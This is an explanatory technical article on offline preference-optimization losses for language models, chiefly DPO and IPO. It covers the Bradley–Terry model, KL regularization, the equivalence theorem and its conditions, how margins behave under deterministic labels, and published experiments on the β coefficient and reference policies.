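# How offline preference losses regularize a language model

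## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the missing penalty

Offline preference losses are training objectives for fine-tuning a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. The best known of these losses is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. An offline loss combines these two stages by fitting the language model directly to the preference data, and the model generates no text during training.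 *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes this as a regularized classification problem.

This saves a lot of computation. It also removes the penalty from the training loss, although most derivations of these losses start with that penalty.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. In this setting the model is called a policy, written π(y|x), or π(y) where the prompt is clear. Preference training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to assign higher probability to given target responses. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the copy being trained is π_θ.

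In the textbook procedure, developers sample two responses per prompt from the SFT model and ask a rater which is better, which gives a preference pair consisting of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Practice can be looser, as in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. For a movie-review task, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts from their own SFT model and used a sentiment classifier to label the six possible pairs. For summarization, they reused human labels on the outputs of a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used a public set of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large model. They had no matching SFT model for the dialogue data, so they built a reference by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch with the data but may not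 remove it. Because the distribution that produced the responses can differ from π_ref, it needs its own symbol, μ.

Raters disagree about which of two responses is better. When Rafailov and colleagues collected several human judgments per comparison on summaries, pairs of raters agreed 65% of the time when the two summaries were close in quality and 87% of the time when one was much worse. Theorists therefore treat a preference as a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines p(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′.

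The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties these probabilities to scores. It assumes that each response has a single number r(y), its reward, and that

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by two, 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions.

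The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than a consistent order among responses. It sets the log-odds of a preference, log[p/(1 − p)], equal to a difference of two scores, and such differences must sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit the model if and only if these sums are zero. Cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) violate this condition, but preferences with a consistent order can too. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry then requires about 84% to prefer A to C. If the true figure is 70%, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three percentages, however large the network that produces them.

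### The penalized objective and the two directions of KL

Given a reward, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty, with weight β > 0, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)],

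measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for including it: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can lose its diversity and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the asymmetry matters for what a penalty prevents. Reverse KL takes its expectation under the trained policy, KL(π_θ‖target). Forward KL takes it under the target, KL(target‖π_θ). (Some papers attach the two labels the other way round.) Take a prompt with only two possible responses and a reference that gives each a probability of one half:

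| Trained policy | Reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

A policy can drop responses that hold half of the reference's probability with a reverse KL of only log 2, about 0.69 nats, while forward KL grows without bound as the policy's probability for those responses approaches zero. The reverse KL is the larger of the two when the policy favors a response that the reference rarely produces. With two possible responses, if the reference gives the second a probability of 0.01 and the policy raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. If the reference gives it zero probability, reverse KL is infinite. Reverse KL, the direction in the RLHF objective, therefore heavily penalizes responses that the reference almost never produces, but only lightly penalizes the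 policy for dropping responses.

Both directions belong to a wider class. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard definition of an f-divergence: for a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL in the table, and f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL. Other choices, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, balance the two kinds of error differently. The f in a divergence takes a ratio of probabilities, but papers on offline losses also write f for the function that turns a preference margin into a loss.

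### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to one; it depends on the prompt but not on the response. Substituting this definition into the objective and collecting terms gives

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

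The policy π now appears only in the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The unique optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high rewards.

A smaller coefficient β makes the reweighting steeper. If π_ref splits its probability equally between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 0.525 at β = 10, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability for any finite reward.

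π* is hard to use even when the formula is known, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids computing this sum by using sampling and reinforcement learning to approach π*.

### How the penalty disappears from the loss

DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

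r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The troublesome constant is still there. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β (log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

Now put the model under training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*. The bracket becomes the log-ratio margin,

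ρ = log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

and the reward difference becomes βρ. Any loss that would have trained a reward model on reward differences can train the language model on βρ instead. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, a paper that places many offline methods in one family (GPO), write the general form as the average of f(βρ) over pairs drawn from μ. DPO is the case in which f is the logistic loss. Computing ρ takes four log-probabilities, two from each model, all of them cheap.

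After this substitution, the KL penalty no longer appears explicitly, and no KL divergence is computed. The penalty determined the shape of π*, which supplied the formula for the reward. The coefficient β, which previously weighted the penalty against the reward, now multiplies a margin. A small β still permits large movements, since a given reward difference then corresponds to a larger ρ. At DPO's default of β = 0.1, matching a 73% preference requires a margin of 10 nats, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 22,000. Over a response of 100 tokens, that averages a tenth of a nat per token.

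The loss also now measures only how the ratio between the two responses' probabilities differs from the reference. Suppose the reference gives y_w and y_l a probability of 0.01 each. If training moves them to 0.04 and 0.01, ρ is log 4, about 1.39. If training moves them to 0.004 and 0.001, ρ and the loss on that pair are the same, though three quarters of the pair's probability has gone to other responses. Wills and colleagues note more generally that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

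### The equivalence theorem and its conditions

The usual justification for dropping the explicit penalty is an equivalence between optimal solutions. In the general version by Tang and colleagues, the policy that globally minimizes the offline loss is also the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward function that globally minimizes the corresponding reward-learning loss. The proof uses the fact that every policy with the same support as π_ref defines a reward, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and every reward defines a policy through the formula for π*. Corresponding pairs have equal losses, so a policy with a lower loss would give a reward with a lower loss, and vice versa.

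The theorem holds even when the observed preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this for DPO, provided that the reward-learning loss has a minimizer, which rules out cases where the best reward for some response is infinite. But when the model is wrong, the learned reward represents the preferences only approximately. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), fitting the model then amounts to a KL projection of the observed preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family, which finds the family's closest member. The policy is optimal for that approximation.

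Three other conditions matter more in practice. One is that training reaches the global minimum. The theorem compares global minimizers, but fine-tuning takes a finite number of gradient steps from π_ref. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that arguments of this kind rely heavily on reaching the global minimum, and that local progress on an offline objective need not keep the KL divergence low.

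The policy class must also be able to express the solution. The derivation lets π be any distribution, as if the model stored a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. Their counterexample has three responses, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter θ that assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference is uniform (θ = 0). If comparisons of the first response with the third dominate the data, DPO raises θ to fit them, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. At β = 10 the fit gives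 θ ≈ 0.1, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. The drop is small, but it occurs even with unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Two-stage RLHF, optimizing the true reward over the same one-parameter family, could not have ended with a lower average reward than it started with.

Lastly, the data must cover every response that the policy could produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues assume that μ and π_ref have the same support in their uniqueness proof for their loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that without adequate coverage, a minimizer of the IPO loss can have unbounded KL divergence from the reference.

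Descriptions of DPO often omit these conditions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the common view that the KL constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi more cautiously state that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimization. In a typical RLHF run, the training program samples a response from the current model, computes log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] for that response, and subtracts β times the result from its reward, so the penalty also applies when the model starts to produce new kinds of responses. By contrast, an offline loss contains these log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset, and only as differences within a pair. If the loss contains no penalty, what keeps the model near the reference, and on which responses?

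## Direct preference optimization: a logistic loss whose margin can grow without limit

The DPO loss restrains the model through a weight that shrinks as training separates a pair. Averaged over the preference pairs, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(βρ)] = E[log(1 + e^(−βρ))].

Training normally starts from π_θ = π_ref, so every margin ρ begins at zero and every pair starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls toward zero as ρ rises but never reaches it. If training pushes ρ below zero, the loss rises, and its growth becomes nearly linear as ρ gets more negative.

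### A push that fades

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters gives

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(−βρ) (∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l))].

A gradient step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to σ(−βρ). This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin ρ grows, but never reaches zero at a finite margin. With β = 0.1, it is 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats, 0.10 at 22 nats and 0.01 at 46 nats.

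Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they removed the weight. Without it, training pushes the two responses in a pair apart just as strongly when they are already 1,000 nats apart as it did at the start. Because the log-probability of y_w cannot rise above zero, the gap can grow without limit only through the log-probability of y_l, which has no lower bound.

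The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) rearranges the loss to make the reference's role clearer. Let u = [π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w)]^β, and let γ be the same quantity computed from π_ref. Up to a constant, the loss on a pair is log(γ + u), and the weight equals u/(γ + u). So the reference determines where the weight starts to fade, but it does not pull the policy back. For a pair with only one label, the loss never pushes ρ down.

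### The best margin for one pair

A downward push appears when raters disagree. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses, a fraction p prefers the first, and ρ is the margin of the first over the second. The average loss is

−p log σ(βρ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βρ),

and its derivative with respect to ρ is β[σ(βρ) − p]. Votes for the first response push the margin up with strength pσ(−βρ), and votes for the second push it down with strength (1 − p)σ(βρ). The two balance when σ(βρ) = p, which means

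ρ = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)].

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the average loss is strictly convex in ρ, so this is the only minimum. Wills and colleagues prove that, over a whole population of comparisons, an unrestricted predictor minimizes the logistic loss if and only if it equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite where p is 0 or 1.

| Share preferring the first response | Best margin at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
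|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

These margins are in nats. At β = 0.1, the odds between the two responses are multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^10, which is about 59,000 for a 75% preference and about 10^20 for a 99% preference.

The coefficient β scales the optimal margin, but that margin is finite only when annotators disagree about which response is better. At β = 0.1, if one vote in a hundred goes against the majority, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 46 nats. If the votes are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

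### What happens with one label per pair

Some public datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, record a single label for each pair. Every p in such a dataset equals 1, even if a wider population of raters would have disagreed. The loss on a pair then approaches zero whenever π_θ(y_l) goes to zero while π_θ(y_w) stays positive. This holds for any β and any π_ref, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the minimizers are completely independent of π_ref.

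Recurring responses or patterns can prevent margins from growing without limit. If one label puts A over B, another B over C and a third C over A, the three margins must sum to zero, so they cannot all grow. Conflicting labels on similar prompts can have the same effect if the network lacks the capacity to fit each one separately. But when the model can fit every label, the problem is like logistic regression on separable data. Tang and colleagues note that minimizing the logistic loss then keeps increasing the size of the model's predictions toward infinity, even after the model has found the right boundary between the two classes.

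In practice training stops long before that. In a simplified model where the margin ρ is the only parameter and training follows the gradient at a constant rate, βρ eventually grows like the logarithm of training time. At β = 0.1, each tenfold increase in training would add about 23 nats to the margin. Because training stops early, β still matters even though the minimizer does not depend on it. The weight falls to 0.10 at 22 nats if β is 0.1, but only at 220 nats if β is 0.01.

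So the restraint comes from early stopping, the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and limited capacity. Hu and colleagues show that these can lead to a different policy than the KL penalty in the RLHF objective does. In a small synthetic problem with three responses, they trained one policy on the DPO loss and another on the RLHF objective with the true reward, both at β = 0.1, and the two policies nearly coincided. When they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives, the policies moved further apart as the penalty grew. The two objectives share an unconstrained optimum, but they measure error differently away from it. In the two-response case of their proof, DPO minimizes a forward KL divergence and RLHF a reverse one. An early-stopped DPO model may still be good, but its quality can't be attributed to the equivalence theorem.

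### What the trade-off coefficient should do at its extremes

Hu and colleagues also ask how the best policy should change as β varies across its range. They want it to approach the reference policy at the high end, and they consider two possible limits at the low end.

The policy π_BT reproduces the spread of human preferences. It satisfies p(y ≻ y′) = π_BT(y)/[π_BT(y) + π_BT(y′)], so if 75% of raters prefer y to y′, it produces y three times as often as y′. A loss meets the *strong interpolation criterion* if its minimizer moves between π_ref and π_BT, and the *weak interpolation criterion* if it moves between π_ref and a policy that always gives the single most preferred response.

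Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, restate these criteria and prove the same results, before proposing a replacement loss. The results concern exact minimizers over all possible policies, and they need different things from the data:

| Loss | Condition on the preference data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Response pairs come from π_ref, labels follow the true preference probabilities, and all of these lie strictly between 0 and 1 | Meets the weak criterion, not the strong one |
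| IPO | Same sampling, but probabilities of 0 and 1 are allowed | Meets the weak criterion, not the strong one |
| Any loss in a broad family containing DPO, IPO and f-DPO | Same sampling | Cannot meet the strong criterion |
| f-DPO, including DPO | One label for each pair | Minimizers ignore π_ref at every finite β > 0, so there is no interpolation |

f-DPO is a generalization of DPO that starts from an f-divergence penalty instead of the KL penalty. It replaces the logarithm in the margin with f′, the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. For a valid f-DPO loss, f′ goes to minus infinity as its argument goes to zero. Driving π_θ(y_l) to zero therefore makes the margin infinite and the loss zero, just as in DPO. Changing the divergence does not repair the problem with single labels.

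The impossibility result has a short proof. If a loss depends on the log-ratio margin and the best margin for a pair of responses is a finite number B, the trained policy's odds between them are e^B times the reference's odds, so the reference still influences the result. Removing that influence requires B to go to infinity, and then the policy puts all its probability on one response instead of matching the distribution of preferences.

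DPO can worsen the policy on prompts where the reference already matches raters' preferences. Suppose 75% of raters prefer y to y′, and the reference already produces them in a ratio of three to one. At β = 1, DPO adds a margin of log 3, which raises the ratio to nine to one. In a related theorem, Hu and colleagues prove that any loss in the broad family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must worsen it on some prompts where the reference was optimal.

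Both papers' versions of the theorem assume one response pair per prompt and Bradley–Terry preferences strictly between 0 and 1. The 2025 version, by Hu and colleagues, also requires at least one well-handled prompt and one badly handled prompt to have the same preference probability. The proof needs this condition because the best margin depends on that probability. Without it, the theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose raters split evenly on the well-handled prompt and 75–25 on the badly handled one, while the reference model splits evenly on both. DPO at β = 1 then leaves the well-handled prompt unchanged and corrects the badly handled one exactly.

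The strong criterion and the preservation theorem are criticisms of the RLHF objective itself, whose optimal policy also collapses onto the best response as β goes to zero and also sharpens a reference that already matches the raters. Someone who wants the highest-reward answer may be content with that, and Hu and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the application. The result for single labels is more serious for DPO because it has no separate KL penalty, whereas RLHF would still apply one to whatever finite rewards its reward model had learned.

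### Experiments on β and the reference

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that β has a large effect on real models, even though it drops out of the finite-sample minimizer. They trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (the latter called Tulu 2) on 64,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with preferences derived from GPT-4's scores. They trained for three passes through the data and selected the checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs. The score is a win rate, in percent, against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge and a correction for length.

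| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models did best with β well below the common setting of 0.1, and both soon got worse as β fell past its best value. For Tulu 2, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 erased the whole gain. These results are consistent with the theory about minimizers, since choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss is a form of early stopping. They show how β affects the course of training up to the stopping point.

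Liu and colleagues then compared the probabilities of individual tokens with those under the reference model. As β fell, a small set of tokens changed much more than the rest, some by an average of 10 nats. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response, lost the most probability. Smaller β generally produced longer answers. A response can thus have a moderate total margin even when one token's probability has changed extremely.

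They also removed the reference, using β log π_θ(y) as the reward instead of β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)]. This replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness. With the best β for each method, the Mistral model scored 12.84 without the reference and 16.25 with it. Its answers averaged 745 tokens without the reference, 359 with it, and 205 before preference training. A third version used the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt as its reference and scored 13.63.

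The version without a reference model needed β = 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation is the shape of the loss. At β = 100, the weight falls below 0.01 once the log-probability of y_w exceeds that of y_l by just 0.05 nats. Training therefore nearly stops pushing the two apart as soon as the model ranks them correctly, so a very large β partly substitutes for the missing reference.

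Tuning β also changed how DPO compared with ORPO, which trains without a reference model. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, above the 13.42 of an earlier DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but below the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01.

The reference need not be the starting model. With a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the Mistral-7B model reached 20.25 at β = 1. The same reference did not help Tulu 2, which scored 7.85 at best and degenerated when trained at β = 0.1 and below. Tulu 2 gained from a Llama 3 reference, however, reaching 11.17. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference must be closely related to the trained model to help, but two models and two references are little evidence for a general rule. The study also used GPT-4 as the judge and small models from 2023, so the best values of β may not carry over to current models.

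### What statistical theory can guarantee

Wills and colleagues connect the loss to what they call contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which ρ has the right sign. The sign is right when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss. An excess of 0.0002 nats therefore guarantees accuracy within 2 percentage points of the best possible, while an excess of 0.02 nats guarantees only that it is within 20 points.

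A model can have high accuracy in this sense and still often give the rejected response the higher probability. On held-out pairs, Liu and colleagues found that for Mistral at β = 0.1, ρ had the right sign in 72% of pairs, but the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 49.5%. At β = 0.005 the second figure rose to 70%, but the quality of the model's answers had already fallen, so neither measure can safely replace reading the answers.

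Wills and colleagues also bound the excess loss that is unavoidable when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. They sum the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero when the model holds, and square the result. The excess loss is at most 1/24 of the average of these squares. For the earlier example, in which 70% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the bound is about 0.007 nats if the three responses appear equally often in the data. A larger network cannot remove this excess loss, but here it is small, and the best-fitting scores still rank all three responses correctly.

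Their guarantee for finite datasets requires clipping each response's score to between −B and B, which DPO does not do. Clipping keeps |βρ| from exceeding 2B. One error term in the bound is proportional to log(1 + e^(2B)), which grows roughly linearly with B, so the bound would be useless without a cap. Their results on the effect of misfit also assume that the preference log-odds have a finite mean square. This excludes deterministic preferences, which they leave to future work.

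### How often preferences are deterministic

DPO's defenders can answer that p is rarely 1 for human judgments. Rafailov and colleagues' raters agreed 65% of the time on close summary comparisons and 87% of the time on clear ones. If every comparison within each group had the same preference probability, these rates would imply p of about 0.77 and 0.93. The best margins at β = 0.1 would then be about 12 and 26 nats, which are large but finite.

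Even with only one recorded label per pair, the first pass through the data still reflects how raters' opinions are split, because each label is a fresh draw from those opinions. The average gradient is therefore the gradient for the whole population, which lowers a margin that has passed its proper value. When training repeats the same pairs, the model can begin to fit each recorded label as if it were certain. This is a good reason to stop after one epoch or to monitor the loss on held-out pairs.

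The logistic loss also has some experimental support. Tang and colleagues describe deterministic preferences as a pathological case. When they tuned β for each loss in their experiments, the logistic loss and its alternatives achieved similar trade-offs between performance and regularization.

This defence is weaker when the labels come from a machine. A program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct gives the same verdict every time, and a judge model run without randomness usually does too. In those datasets p really is 1, and collecting more labels will not produce the disagreement that would stop DPO from increasing the margin.

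## Identity preference optimization: a squared loss that aims at a fixed margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives each pair a finite target margin, even when every label agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived it after tracing DPO's weak restraint to the way its objective scores strong preferences. The IPO loss on a pair is

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ > 0 is the weight on the KL penalty in the objective behind it. The loss is zero when ρ reaches 1/(2τ) and rises on both sides of that point.

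### From log-odds to win rates

The derivation starts from a general objective called ΨPO:

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy supplies a response y, the data distribution μ supplies an opponent y′, and a non-decreasing function Ψ turns the probability that y wins into a score. The optimal policy has the same form as π* in RLHF, with the average score in place of the reward:

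π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))]/τ).

RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred, averaged over competing responses, equal its reward r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect the optimum.

But log-odds rise steeply near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its score, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the score is infinite, so no finite τ can balance it. A small dataset can produce this case by chance. If 80% of raters prefer y to y′ and three of them vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y. The estimated preference is then 100%, and the optimal policy for that estimate never produces y′.

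Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF partly avoids this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks that protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as one of two motives for IPO. The other is that a policy optimized for a fitted Bradley–Terry reward may not be good when judged by the preference probabilities themselves.

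A bounded Ψ avoids the infinite scores, and the simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The objective then becomes the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues describe this as the RLHF objective with the average win probability as the reward. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1, and π* can shift the log-odds between them by at most 1/τ relative to the reference. The win rate is also defined even when the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

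Suppose there are only two responses, y1 always beats y2, and both μ and π_ref are uniform. Each response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, so the win rates are 3/4 for y1 and 1/4 for y2. The optimal policy gives y1 a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. A larger τ therefore keeps the policy closer to π_ref, whereas DPO would give y1 a probability of 1 at all three settings.

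### How the win rate becomes a squared loss

Write p(y ≻ μ) for the average win rate of y. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio margin between any two responses is

[p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ.

One could train π_θ to match these margins by least squares, but the win rates are unknown, and a dataset contains only individual votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that these votes are enough, because replacing the difference in win rates with 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost changes the average squared error only by a constant.

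This replacement is wrong for any particular pair, since one vote against one opponent is weak evidence about an average over all opponents. It works on average because the margin is a difference between a quantity that depends only on y and the same quantity for y′, and because the two responses are independent draws from μ. Pairing a model's best sample with its worst violates the assumption of independent draws. The loss can still be computed on such data, but its minimizer is no longer guaranteed to optimize the win-rate objective.

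Each recorded preference enters the average twice, once with the winner listed first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser listed first and a target of 0. Together they give

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²),

which is the IPO loss plus a constant. The target 1/(2τ) is the midpoint of the two.

Tang and colleagues write this loss as (βρ − 1)² to fit their general form f(βρ). This equals β²(ρ − 1/β)², so the two versions have the same target when β = 2τ. The factor β² scales the gradients, which changes the suitable learning rate but not the minimizer.

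Other papers define β differently. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) writes the target as 1/(2β), so β = 0.1 means a target of 5 nats there and 10 nats in the notation of Tang and colleagues. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses β for 1/τ, so a larger β raises the target instead of lowering it. A published value of β for IPO therefore can't be interpreted without its formula. Here β = 2τ throughout.

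### The best margin and the pull back toward it

Suppose again that a fraction p of raters prefers the first response of a pair. Votes for the second response see the margin with its sign flipped, so the average loss is

p(βρ − 1)² + (1 − p)(βρ + 1)².

Its derivative with respect to ρ is 2β[βρ − (2p − 1)], which is zero at

ρ = (2p − 1)/β.

| Share preferring the first response | Best margin at β = 0.1, in nats | Factor by which the odds change |
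|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 |

For a pair considered on its own, the best margin is at most 1/β. With β = 0.1, this lets the ratio of the two responses' probabilities change from its reference value by a factor of up to about 22,000. That limit is large but finite, and a larger β lowers it even when the raters are unanimous.

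The gradient of the loss for one recorded preference is

2β(βρ − 1)(∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l)).

At ρ = 0, a descent step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The push weakens in proportion to the remaining distance to the target and vanishes there. Beyond the target, the step lowers the probability of y_w relative to y_l. With β = 0.1, this reverse push is as strong at ρ = 20 nats as the initial push was at ρ = 0, and twice as strong at 30 nats. DPO never reverses its push on a pair whose labels all agree.

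*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the equations of motion for a policy with two responses. Under continuous gradient descent, the IPO margin approaches 1/(2τ) exponentially. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the limit moves to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), the formula above with p = 1 − ε, and the rate of approach stays the same.

They then tracked margins in real models. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and τ = 0.1, the predicted margin is 5. IPO's margin stayed near that value, while DPO's had reached 1,540 by step 2,000. Six more models from five families showed the same contrast. The exact target is a less reliable prediction than the bound, though. On other datasets, the IPO margin was 8.5 (school mathematics), 1.1 (programming) and about 0 (a larger set of competition mathematics). Some deviation is expected because all pairs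 share the network's parameters, so an update for one pair also changes the margins of others. Xu and colleagues also varied τ between 0.01 and 0.2 and report that the results supported the predicted end point.

### Three responses in order

Pairs can also interact by sharing responses, as in a bandit problem from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The problem has no prompt, and the policy chooses among three fixed responses, y1, y2 and y3. The reference gives each a probability of 1/3. The dataset holds one comparison per pair: y1 beat y2, y2 beat y3, and y1 beat y3.

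Let a be the margin of y1 over y2 and b the margin of y2 over y3. The margin of y1 over y3 must then be a + b. At β = 1 the total IPO loss is

(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a + b − 1)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2, so a = b = 2/3. The probabilities are proportional to e^(4/3), e^(2/3) and 1, so they are about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

The two adjacent pairs fall short of their target of 1, at 2/3, and the outer pair overshoots it, at 4/3. The outer pair's gradient exactly cancels the gradient from each adjacent pair. So the limit of 1/β applies to an isolated pair, and a pair that shares responses with others can exceed it. The bound from the objective, 1/τ = 2/β, still holds.

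The average win rates give the same answer. If we count each response's comparison with itself as half a win, y1 wins 5/6 of its comparisons, y2 wins 1/2 and y3 wins 1/6. Neighbouring rates differ by 1/3, and dividing by τ = 1/2 gives 2/3.

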